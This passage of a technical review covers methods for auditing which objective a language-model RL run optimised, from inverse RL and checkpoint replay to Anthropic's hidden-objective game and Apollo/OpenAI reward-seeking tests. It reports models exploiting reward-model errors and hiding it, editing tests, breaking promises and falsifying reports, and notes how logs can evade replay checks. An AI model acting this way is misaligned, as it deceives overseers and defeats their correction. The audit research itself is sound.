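For cases without such a checkpoint, Ramponi and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on large weights to the fit. This stabilises the estimate by favouring an even split between the rewards, which may be wrong. For example, if the true weights were (2, 0), a penalty of 0.1 times the squared weights would give estimates of about (1.0, 0.9) even if the auditor measured the update perfectly. The second reward would get a weight of 0.9 although the run never used it.

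Ramponi and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated weights. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of samples per checkpoint and grows as the features become harder to separate. Adding checkpoints reduces only part of the bound, because noise in the estimated gradients biases the fit. For example, if there is a single feature and the noise in each gradient estimate is as large as the gradient itself, the estimated weight will be about half the true one, however many checkpoints the auditor has. The bound also grows with the number of parameters, so it is too loose to be useful for a model with billions of them.

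### Experiments with small learners

The first experiments used a grid with five regions, whose rewards were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. LOGEL recovered the reward weights from a single update when it had the true policy parameters and enough samples, but it needed several updates when it had only five short trajectories per checkpoint. The bias from noisy gradients had no visible effect, but Ramponi and colleagues normalised the weights before comparing them, which would hide any bias that shrank all five by the same factor.

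Outside observers often cannot see the learner's parameters. In that case, LOGEL fits a policy to the behaviour recorded at each stage and uses that policy's parameters in place of the learner's. It then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights. Doubling every weight and halving every learning rate would give the same updates, so this version can recover only the ratios between weights. It worked on the grid for four kinds of learner, including some that do not follow a policy gradient.

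For two simulated robots trained with PPO, LOGEL recovered the rewards from updates 10 to 20, because earlier updates were too noisy. New agents trained on the recovered rewards performed well, although one robot learned more slowly than under the true reward.

In a driving simulation, the true reward put 99.80% of its weight on avoiding crashes and 0.17% on time, while LOGEL estimated 94.24% and 4.01%. It identified the dominant term but overstated the weight on time by a factor of about 24. An auditor looking for a small, undeclared reward term would need much more accurate estimates.

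LOGEL also needs the right features. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) replace LOGEL's weighted sum of features with a neural network that can represent any reward. They assume a known learning rate and estimate the learner's policies from behaviour alone. One episode has too little data to estimate a policy, so they pool consecutive episodes into bundles. A larger bundle has more data but mixes policies that differ more.

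They tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid with 5,000 episodes in bundles of 15. A policy trained on the recovered reward averaged 57.8, against 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 750 episodes were enough to show the rough shape of the reward, but estimates varied most for squares the learner rarely visited. The similar scores are weak evidence that the recovered reward is right, since many different rewards lead to the same behaviour.

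### What exact gradients cannot settle

Even perfect measurements of every update would not determine the reward. If the final state has zero potential, potential shaping changes the return of every complete episode only by −Φ(s₀), which the policy cannot affect, so the gradient of the expected return stays the same. Two runs that start from the same parameters and use exact gradients, one with shaping and one without, would therefore produce identical checkpoints. In LOGEL, a shaping feature has zero gradient at every checkpoint, so including one makes the matrix that LOGEL has to invert non-invertible.

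Real runs depart from exact gradients in ways that can distinguish two reward schemes with the same exact gradient. In the earlier example of the answer "391", for instance, one scheme gave a reward of 1 at the end, and the other gave 0.6 after "39" and 0.4 after "1".

- Truncation: if a length limit cuts the answer off after "39", the model receives 0.6 under the instalment scheme and nothing under the other. The final potential no longer cancels, so the expected updates differ.
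- Biased advantage estimates: some runs train a critic, a second model that predicts future reward, and weight each token by its immediate reward plus the change in the critic's prediction. With an untrained critic that always predicts zero, "39" gets a weight of 0.6 under one scheme and 0 under the other. The gap closes as the critic learns. The update rule that Sivakumar and colleagues print weights each action by its immediate reward alone, so there the gap would never close.
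- Normalisation: suppose a batch has a right and a wrong answer to each of two prompts, with rewards of 1 and 0, and that shaping adds 5 to both rewards for one prompt. GRPO normalises within each prompt, so its weights stay the same. If the code instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, the gap between the right and wrong answers' weights falls from 2 to 0.39.
- Sampling noise: if the code weights each token by the rewards from that token onwards, the "1" in "391" gets 1 under one scheme and 0.4 under the other. The effect averages out over many samples, but an auditor who knows which answers were in the batch can detect it in a single update.

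GRPO's weights usually depend only on an answer's total reward, so an auditor of a GRPO run could not distinguish between the two schemes, no matter how many complete answers they had.

### Applying the method to language models

The auditor first needs a list of candidate reward terms. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends logging each reward component separately, and such a log would supply most of the list.

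An auditor can leave a reward term off the list of candidates and not notice. Suppose the run rewards only the second feature in the earlier example, whose gradient is (1, 0.1), but the auditor has listed only the first, whose gradient is (1, 0). The best fit gives the first feature a weight of 1 and accounts for 99% of the squared length of the update, so the auditor could wrongly conclude that the run rewards the first feature.

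The prompts also affect what the auditor can recover, because under GRPO a prompt whose answers all score the same provides no reward signal. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tests whether an auditor can tell which prompts a run used, and finds this hardest for prompts the model had already mastered or never learned to solve. A reward term that mattered only on such prompts would be equally hard to find.

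Most runs use Adam or a similar optimiser, so the change in parameters is not proportional to the gradient. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. In the example with true weights of (1, 1), the gradient (2, 0.1) would produce a step proportional to (1, 1). An auditor who treated this as a plain gradient step would estimate the weights as −9 and 10.

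The saved optimiser state avoids this error. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradients, usually updated as m_t = 0.9 m_{t−1} + 0.1 g_t. The auditor can calculate g_t from the averages at two consecutive steps, as (m_t − 0.9 m_{t−1})/0.1, without knowing the learning rate. This multiplies rounding errors in m by about ten, so the averages must be stored at high precision. If the code clips large gradients, the result is the gradient after clipping.

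Developers seldom save checkpoints at consecutive steps. Suppose a run uses plain gradient steps to maximise the success rate on one question, and the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 between two checkpoints. The gradient grows between the checkpoints, so an auditor who used only the gradient at the first one would estimate a reward weight of 1.84 when the true weight was 1.

Saving every step would solve this but take a lot of storage. At four bytes per number, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model and Adam's two running averages take up 84 GB, so saving them at each of 2,000 steps would require 168 TB. Saving widely spaced states and recomputing the steps between them when needed takes less storage. *Verde* (2025) does this to settle disputes between parties who ran the same training program and got different results. The parties find the first interval in which their checkpoints differ,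 rerun it with more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat until they reach a single step. With ten checkpoints at each level, they rerun about 11% of the program.

### Replaying a logged step

If the auditor has the training code, recomputing a step also tests whether that code is what ran. The replay check has four stages.

1. Load the saved parameters and optimiser state from just before the step.
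2. Load the logged prompts, answers and rewards.
3. Run the update code on them.
4. Compare the resulting change in parameters with the difference between the two checkpoints.

If the changes match, the auditor can apply the analysis of the update line to the actual run. If they don't, the discrepancy may show what is missing. Suppose the update calculated from the code is (1, 0), but the checkpoints differ by (1.2, 0.02). The remainder, (0.2, 0.02), is exactly 0.2 times the gradient of the second feature, which would point to an undeclared bonus for that feature. In effect, the auditor applies LOGEL to the part of the update that the code doesn't account for.

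The check takes the logged answers as given. If a provider secretly discarded all answers that mentioned a competitor before writing the log, every update would still replay correctly. The auditor also needs evidence that the answers are a fair sample from the model, and rerunning the environment does not provide that evidence. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) replays logged actions to confirm that they lead to the recorded states and rewards, and notes that this does not certify the original training process or the optimiser's state.

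Summary statistics are a poor substitute for replay. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters and fabricated some runs by copying gradient statistics from genuine ones. Re-executing short segments exposed the fabricated runs, but none of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish them from honest ones.

Signed records can make fabrication harder without the provider having to store every state. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a program running alongside the training code signs fingerprints of the parameters, optimiser state and data at every update, and replays some steps at random. For a 2-billion-parameter model, this took at most 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory of ordinary training. The practical version works only if the provider cannot tamper with the signing program. The fingerprints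 contain no usable gradients, so they can help confirm a run's history but not estimate its reward.

### Numerical differences between honest replays

Deterministic settings remove the floating-point differences that can make the results of honest replays differ, but only if the developers turn them on before training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found that fine-tuning with default settings did not reproduce exactly, even with a fixed random seed. Runs in deterministic mode did reproduce exactly, and the mode added no overhead at that scale. But these runs differed from the default runs from the first steps, so an auditor could not use deterministic mode afterwards to reproduce a default run exactly.

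Determinism can slow larger jobs much more. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning project whose developers rejected strict determinism because they expected it to make training three to five times slower. Deterministic text generation is also slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early implementation from Thinking Machines Lab cut throughput by about 61.5%, and that later work by the SGLang team reduced the overhead to about 34%.

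Auditors can instead allow for small differences. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replays honest training on ten processor models, measures how much the gradients vary, and rejects any later replay that exceeds three times that variation. Without the factor of three, it rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals under fixed settings. With the factor, it rejected up to 1.1% when a tolerance from one dataset was reused on another. It caught every ordinary attack tested, such as skipping data or using stale gradients. On Qwen3, it still caught them with saved states 2,000 steps apart, which reduced storage by a factor of 1,996. These tests used only supervised training, so they do not show how well the method would work when the model also generates its own data.

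A tolerance can hide a weak reward term that acts in the same direction at every step. The auditor can look for such a term by averaging the discrepancies over many steps. If numerical error along a feature's gradient averages to zero and has a standard deviation of 1% of the update, a hidden term that contributes 0.1% of the update would bring the average to three standard errors from zero after about 900 steps. But some numerical errors in reinforcement learning do not average to zero.

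### When sampling and training software disagree

Large reinforcement learning systems usually generate answers with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load the same parameters. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found differences close to rounding error in an ordinary model. The differences were occasionally much larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components, because a tiny numerical change can alter which components the model uses.

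This mismatch adds a term to the effective objective that is not in the code. Suppose the training software gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, but the sampling software produces A 60% of the time. Both tokens have an advantage weight of 1, so the expected update should be zero. With the log-odds of A as the only parameter, each sampled A contributes +0.5 to the update and each sampled B contributes −0.5. The expected update is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, which makes A more likely. If both weights were −1, A would become less likely.

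*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) gives the general formula for the extra term. At each point in the text, the term is the average advantage at that point times a gradient step that reduces KL(q‖π), where q is the sampler's distribution. Training therefore pulls the model towards the sampler's probabilities where the text so far tends to lead to good answers, and pushes it away where the text tends to lead to bad ones. Subtracting the average reward for each prompt does not remove the term, because the average advantage can still be nonzero partway through an answer.

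They separated the numerical part of the mismatch, which stays roughly constant, from the part caused by sampling with out-of-date parameters, which grows as training changes the model. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on an arithmetic puzzle for 40 steps. Test accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5% with matching samples, but only to 26.4% when the sampler stored its parameters at low precision. When the sampler kept the initial parameters throughout, accuracy fell to 0.2%.

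Even the ordinary numerical mismatch between the sampler and the training software can ruin a longer run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the training software's exactly. In a REINFORCE run on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the training reward with vLLM fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact it reached 0.753. In the first ten steps of another vLLM run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to their advantage weights, while none did with VeXact.

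The logs may not reveal the problem. In a GRPO run from the same experiments, the training reward dropped from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps while the logged KL estimates stayed close to those of the VeXact run. The code recomputed the old probabilities with the training software, so the KL estimates could not show that the sampler's probabilities were different.

Developers can correct for the mismatch by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of the training probability to the sampling probability. Yu and colleagues explain that rare, very large ratios make this correction unstable, so programs usually cap them. Capping reintroduces some bias, and an auditor needs to record the cap as part of the update rule. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) takes the cleaner approach of removing the mismatch at its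 source, using calculations that give identical results however the system divides the model among processors.

A replay check can pass even when the mismatch is severe, because it reuses the sampler's answers and so reproduces the distorted update. To detect the distortion, the auditor needs the sampler's probability for each logged token. The auditor could then recompute the training software's probabilities from the parameters that generated the answers, and measure how far the two sets differ. If the log also holds the sampler's probabilities for the other likely tokens, the auditor can estimate the extra term in the objective.

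## Inferring the objective from the finished model

Outside auditors rarely get optimiser states or reward logs. They may have only the finished model and the model the run started from. In theory, many different rewards would explain the finished model's behaviour equally well. Researchers have still tried to infer the objective, mostly on models whose training they knew, so that they could check their answers.

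### Extracting a toxicity reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to apply IRL to language models. They trained two Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They looked for a reward of the form w·h(o) + b, where h(o) is the base model's internal representation of a text o. They fitted w and b so that non-toxic texts scored higher than toxic ones, and made the loss twice as steep for pairs scored in the wrong order.

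The recovered rewards classified held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly higher than the classifier that had supplied the true reward. The recovered rewards therefore differ from the true reward, and these scores measure their agreement with the dataset's labels rather than with that reward. The fit also appears to have used labelled sentences from a public dataset instead of text that the trained models wrote. If so, it would have produced a toxicity detector regardless of what the models were trained to do.

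A smaller demonstration did use a model's own outputs. A 70-million-parameter model completed short sentences with a toxic or non-toxic adjective, and the recovered rewards had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true rewards, on a scale from −1 to 1.

IRL was also ambiguous in practice, as each of 60 passes through the data gave a different reward. Eight of these rewards classified about equally well, but some gave large penalties to toxic text while others gave large bonuses to harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as an advantage, because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. But an auditor wants to know which reward the run used, and can't determine that from classification accuracy.

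In some runs the recovered reward did no better than guessing, which the paper attributes to poor reinforcement learning in the original run. For an auditor who did not know the objective, another possible explanation would be that the run had optimised something other than toxicity.

### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, replace the single estimate with a probability distribution over rewards. Their method needs pairs of texts that continue the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the base model. They assume that the reward is θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a fixed list of features taken from the model's internal states and θ is a list of unknown weights. They also assume that the trained model's text "wins" each pair with probability

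σ(α θ·Δφ)

where Δφ is the difference between the two texts' features, α is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Before seeing any pairs, they treat every weight as equally likely to be positive or negative. Bayes' rule then shifts the distribution towards weights that explain the pairs. They process the data in five rounds, and the distribution from each round is the starting point for the next.

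They tested this on Llama models that they had trained with a toxicity classifier or a helpfulness model as the reward.

| Objective | Model size | Pairs in which the trained model's text scores higher | AUROC on single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low toxicity | 1 billion | 75.2% | 0.83 |
| Low toxicity | 8 billion | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness | 1 billion | 72.5% | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness | 8 billion | 72.9% | 0.70 |

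AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good text scores above a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing gives 0.5. It is better evidence here than performance on pairs, because a reward could do well on pairs by responding to any trait that distinguishes the two models, such as length, even if the run never rewarded that trait.

Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the logarithm of the distribution's volume (the log-determinant of its covariance). For the 1-billion-parameter model, this was −196 after fitting in a single round and −897 after five rounds. The drop is a total over all the weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 dimensions of this model's internal states, the typical uncertainty about a weight fell by only about 16%. Accuracy on pairs was slightly lower after five rounds, although AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.83.

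The narrowing may also overstate how much the auditor has learned, because the method approximates the distribution by treating the weights as independent. For example, if polite texts are always longer by the same amount, the data determine only the sum of the weights on politeness and length. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the data fix the sum to within 0.1, the correct standard deviation of each weight is still about 0.71, since one can rise as the other falls. The independent approximation would give 0.10, making an auditor confident about how the reward divides between politeness and length when the data don't determine the split.

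The auditor can also use the distribution to flag texts on which the inferred reward is unreliable, by calculating how much each text's score varies across the plausible weights. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, this variance distinguished the affected outputs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88. The best single reward reached 0.63 to 0.71, and an ordinary toxicity classifier performed close to chance.

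The variance also correlated at 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data, but the formula almost guarantees this because, with standardised features, the variance is a weighted sum of squared distances from the training average. The flag therefore detects unfamiliar text. If a misleading keyword had appeared throughout the training pairs, the method could have given it a large weight with little uncertainty, and nothing would have warned the auditor.

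When the base model was retrained with the recovered rewards as a final check, those from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The reward from the first round produced a model that avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Retraining is a stricter test than classification because it exposes errors on texts that neither original model would have written. Passing it shows that the recovered reward can produce the behaviour, but not that the developers used it.

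Toxicity is also an easy target for a method that assumes a weighted sum of features, and the texts were only about 20 tokens long.

### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has no candidate objective in mind can compare the model before and after fine-tuning and look for whatever changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in internal activity at each of the first five tokens, then translated that difference into the words it most resembles. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity as it generated text, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed.

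One test model had learned to prefer cats from training only on number sequences. Its activation difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

They gave these results to an AI agent, which could also ask both models a few questions, and graded its description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required identifying the broad topic, and higher grades required details. The 33 test models included some that had learned false facts from invented documents, some that had learned to give bad advice, and some that played a word-guessing game.

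| What the agent had | Broad objective found (grade 2 or more) | Detailed description (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions and sample answers | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences usually revealed the subject of the training data but less often what the model had learned about it. For example, if a model was trained on false baking advice, the agent might recognise that the data was about baking without finding the false claims.

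*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares the models' outputs instead, so the auditor needs no access to internal activity. At each position in a sample of web text, it takes the fine-tuned model's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) for every possible next token and subtracts the base model's logit. It then lists the tokens with the largest increases at each position and counts how often each token appears in these lists.

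At any one position, the difference in logits equals log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every token. Diff Mining therefore uses the same quantity as the log-ratio formula for recovering rewards, but only to find which words became more likely. It does not assume that the run converged, used a KL penalty or had a reward.

Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation method in every comparison, and agents that received its results scored higher. On models with implanted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. On a model trained on false claims about both cakes and Python comments, a variant that groups tokens by the contexts in which they appear produced one group of cake words, one of coding words, and one almost entirely of fragments in capital letters. The capitals came from the headings of the training documents. An auditor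 could easily mistake such a formatting pattern for part of the objective.

Minder and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to these experiments, arguing that narrowly trained test models are unrealistically easy to read. When every training example concerns cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, even on unrelated text. They tested this by removing the activation difference from the fine-tuned model. Its predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data, and in two of the three models tested they got better on ordinary text, as expected from overfitting.

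Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces sharply, even at one part to ten. At equal parts, no agent averaged above grade 2. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left few or no traces. Kocher and colleagues accept the objection and tested mixtures with up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. Their method still outperformed the others, but a mixture of one subject with web text is much simpler than a commercial run with many datasets and graders.

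Even a clear trace is evidence about the training data and not directly about the objective. For example, training on documents that promote a false claim about cakes and training on documents that debunk it would probably both make the model more likely to produce the word "cake".

### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of a whole audit instead of a single technique. One group used a three-part training process to give Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective.

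1. The group trained the model on invented articles, memos and paper abstracts about 52 supposed errors in reward models. According to these documents, reward models overrate recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and penalise answers that recommend seeing a doctor.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors, with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning.
3. They trained it not to reveal this when questioned.

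The model also began to exploit the five errors the group had left out of the second part, as well as new errors described in a prompt. Marks and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general goal of doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours until discovery | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | Sparse autoencoder |
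| 2 | Model weights and training data | 31 | Sparse autoencoder, and replies that the team began for the model |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Replies that the team began for the model, then a keyword search |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found after more than 70 | None |

The three successful teams all found the invented documents. About 450 of the 4.5 million training texts in a sample (0.01%) were invented, and a single one was enough to explain the model's strange behavior. Teams 1 and 2 found them with sparse autoencoders, by reading the training texts that most strongly activated suspicious features. Team 3 started the model's replies with phrases about things the model should remember not to mention. The completions referred to reward models and a supposed Oxford study, which gave the team search terms.

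The fastest discovery relied on interpretability tools, but they may not have been necessary. Marks and colleagues later entered the sentence Team 1 used into an ordinary semantic search, which does not involve the audited model. One of the invented documents ranked 20th in the results.

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the habits that stemmed from the hidden objective, partly because it could not rule out the simplest explanation, that somebody had trained each habit directly. For example, the teams were asked to explain why the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself. The fine-tuning data contained no examples of this habit, so a team with the data could tell that it must have come from somewhere else.

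The task was probably easier than a real audit because the documents stated the secret outright. A preference hidden in a grader's scores, like the one behind OpenAI's goblins, would leave no such document. But the model was also deliberately trained to keep the secret, which may have made the task unrealistically hard for Team 4. There were only four teams, and they differed in size and background, so the hours they spent are a poor guide to which technique works best.

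Also, the teams succeeded by explaining the learned goal and did not have to recover the reward. Their reinforcement learning data contained only the highest-scoring quarter of episodes, so they could not have compared high and low scores for the same task.

### An automated auditor with the dataset

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has the dataset and the model from before and after fine-tuning. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent this same access and asked it to rate how dangerous each fine-tuning job was. The agent audited eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones, 20 times each with every set of tools. The table shows how many audits of harmful jobs gave a rating above a threshold that only 1% of audits of harmless jobs exceeded.

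| The agent's tools | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard test of harmful answers | 19.4% |
| The dataset | 23.1% |
| The dataset and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| The dataset, questions, and tests adapted to what the dataset contained | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

As in Anthropic's game, questioning the model achieved little without the training data. Reading the data helped most when the agent could use what it found to design a test.

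The 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on one audit. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so the 1% threshold allows one false positive. If it allows none, detection with all tools falls to 6.2%. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.81 with all tools and 0.85 with the dataset alone.

False alarms would also be a problem at scale. If one job in 1,000 were harmful, then in 100,000 jobs the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

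A high score from the agent means that the fine-tuned model is probably dangerous, but it does not show an auditor what the run maximised. Even an ordinary supervised loss can produce a dangerous model if the examples are bad enough.

### The same rewards can produce different goals

Even an auditor who knew the effective objective completely could not deduce from it the goal that the model learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites a well-known example in which a video game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right. During training, an agent that sought the coin and one that ran right could have produced the same actions, rewards and updates, and they would behave differently only after somebody moved the coin.

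Anthropic's game included a similar comparison with a language model. Marks and colleagues repeated the training without the invented documents but kept the later stages, in which the model learned to exploit the 47 errors. This version was much less likely to exploit the five remaining errors or new ones. The reinforcement learning stage used the same reward rule in both versions, so an auditor would have derived the same effective objective for that stage. The models behaved differently because only one had already been trained on the documents' claims about reward models.

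The two runs' logs would have differed, since different models write different answers. But the comparison shows that an auditor of a fine-tuning run also needs to know about earlier training, including training without a reward.

### Instilling opposing beliefs about the grader

The goblin investigation did not establish whether a model that is repeatedly rewarded for a habit learns only the habit or learns to pursue reward. Like the two agents in the coin game, a model that tries to satisfy its grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend may behave identically in ordinary use.

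*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what the model believes its grader wants. It defines reward-seeking as how much these beliefs affect the model's behaviour. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because some models recognise the test and choose the answer they think the evaluators want to see. The researchers instead fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that treat the preference as an established fact.

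Instilling a single belief gave ambiguous evidence about a model's objective. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to comply. Similarly, a model might adopt a grader's preferred style because it assumes users like it too.

The researchers therefore instil two opposing beliefs at once and train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers style f and that another authority D, such as users, prefers the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The measurement is

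gap = R(grader wants f, D wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, D wants f)

where R is how often the copy uses style f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. If the documents simply made f more familiar, both copies would use it more and the effect would largely cancel. When averaging over several tests, the researchers use differences in log-odds, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

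They took several other precautions:

- The documents describe what each authority rewards but never show a model complying, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
- The two authorities get equal numbers of documents and tokens, with a similar structure and tone.
- The main experiments use three coding choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks.
- A fictional EU law serves as an authority that should matter little to a coding model.
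- Comparisons between users, leadership and EU law show whether a change is specific to the grader.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the sign of the gaps correctly matched each version's intended authority. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had moved towards users. That is plausible, but it means that the sign of the gap alone cannot always identify a model's goal.

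They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The grader's gap clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results on the other two were mixed.

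In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
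|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards completion. Most of the gap between its two copies therefore came from the other copy, which became honest after reading that the grader rewards honesty, even though its documents also said that the leadership wanted the task completed. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

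Reward hacking provided an independent check. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the tests. On one coding choice, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had already judged that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly.

The rise across the o3 run has other possible explanations. Later checkpoints might absorb documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations and found none adequate, and a general improvement in memory should also have widened the gaps between the other authorities. It is harder to exclude an improvement in remembering only some authorities' preferences. In one transcript, the late checkpoint remembered that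 the grader preferred single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones. In such cases, the gap partly measures which authority's preference the model remembers, rather than which authority it would choose if it remembered both. The transcript is a hand-picked example, so it does not show how common this is.

An auditor who found little or no gap in a new model could not easily tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed to instill the belief. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and models that could state an instilled belief when asked did not always use it in complex tasks. The fine-tuning might also change the model in unintended ways, and a more capable model might notice that somebody had altered its beliefs. The evidence that reinforcement learning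 increases reward-seeking comes from a single run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks.

The experiment also cannot reveal what o3's graders rewarded during training. The preferences in the documents were invented, so a model that follows them shows a general tendency to do what it thinks a grader wants. Two runs with quite different rewards could produce that tendency, and an auditor could not tell them apart by the size of the gap.
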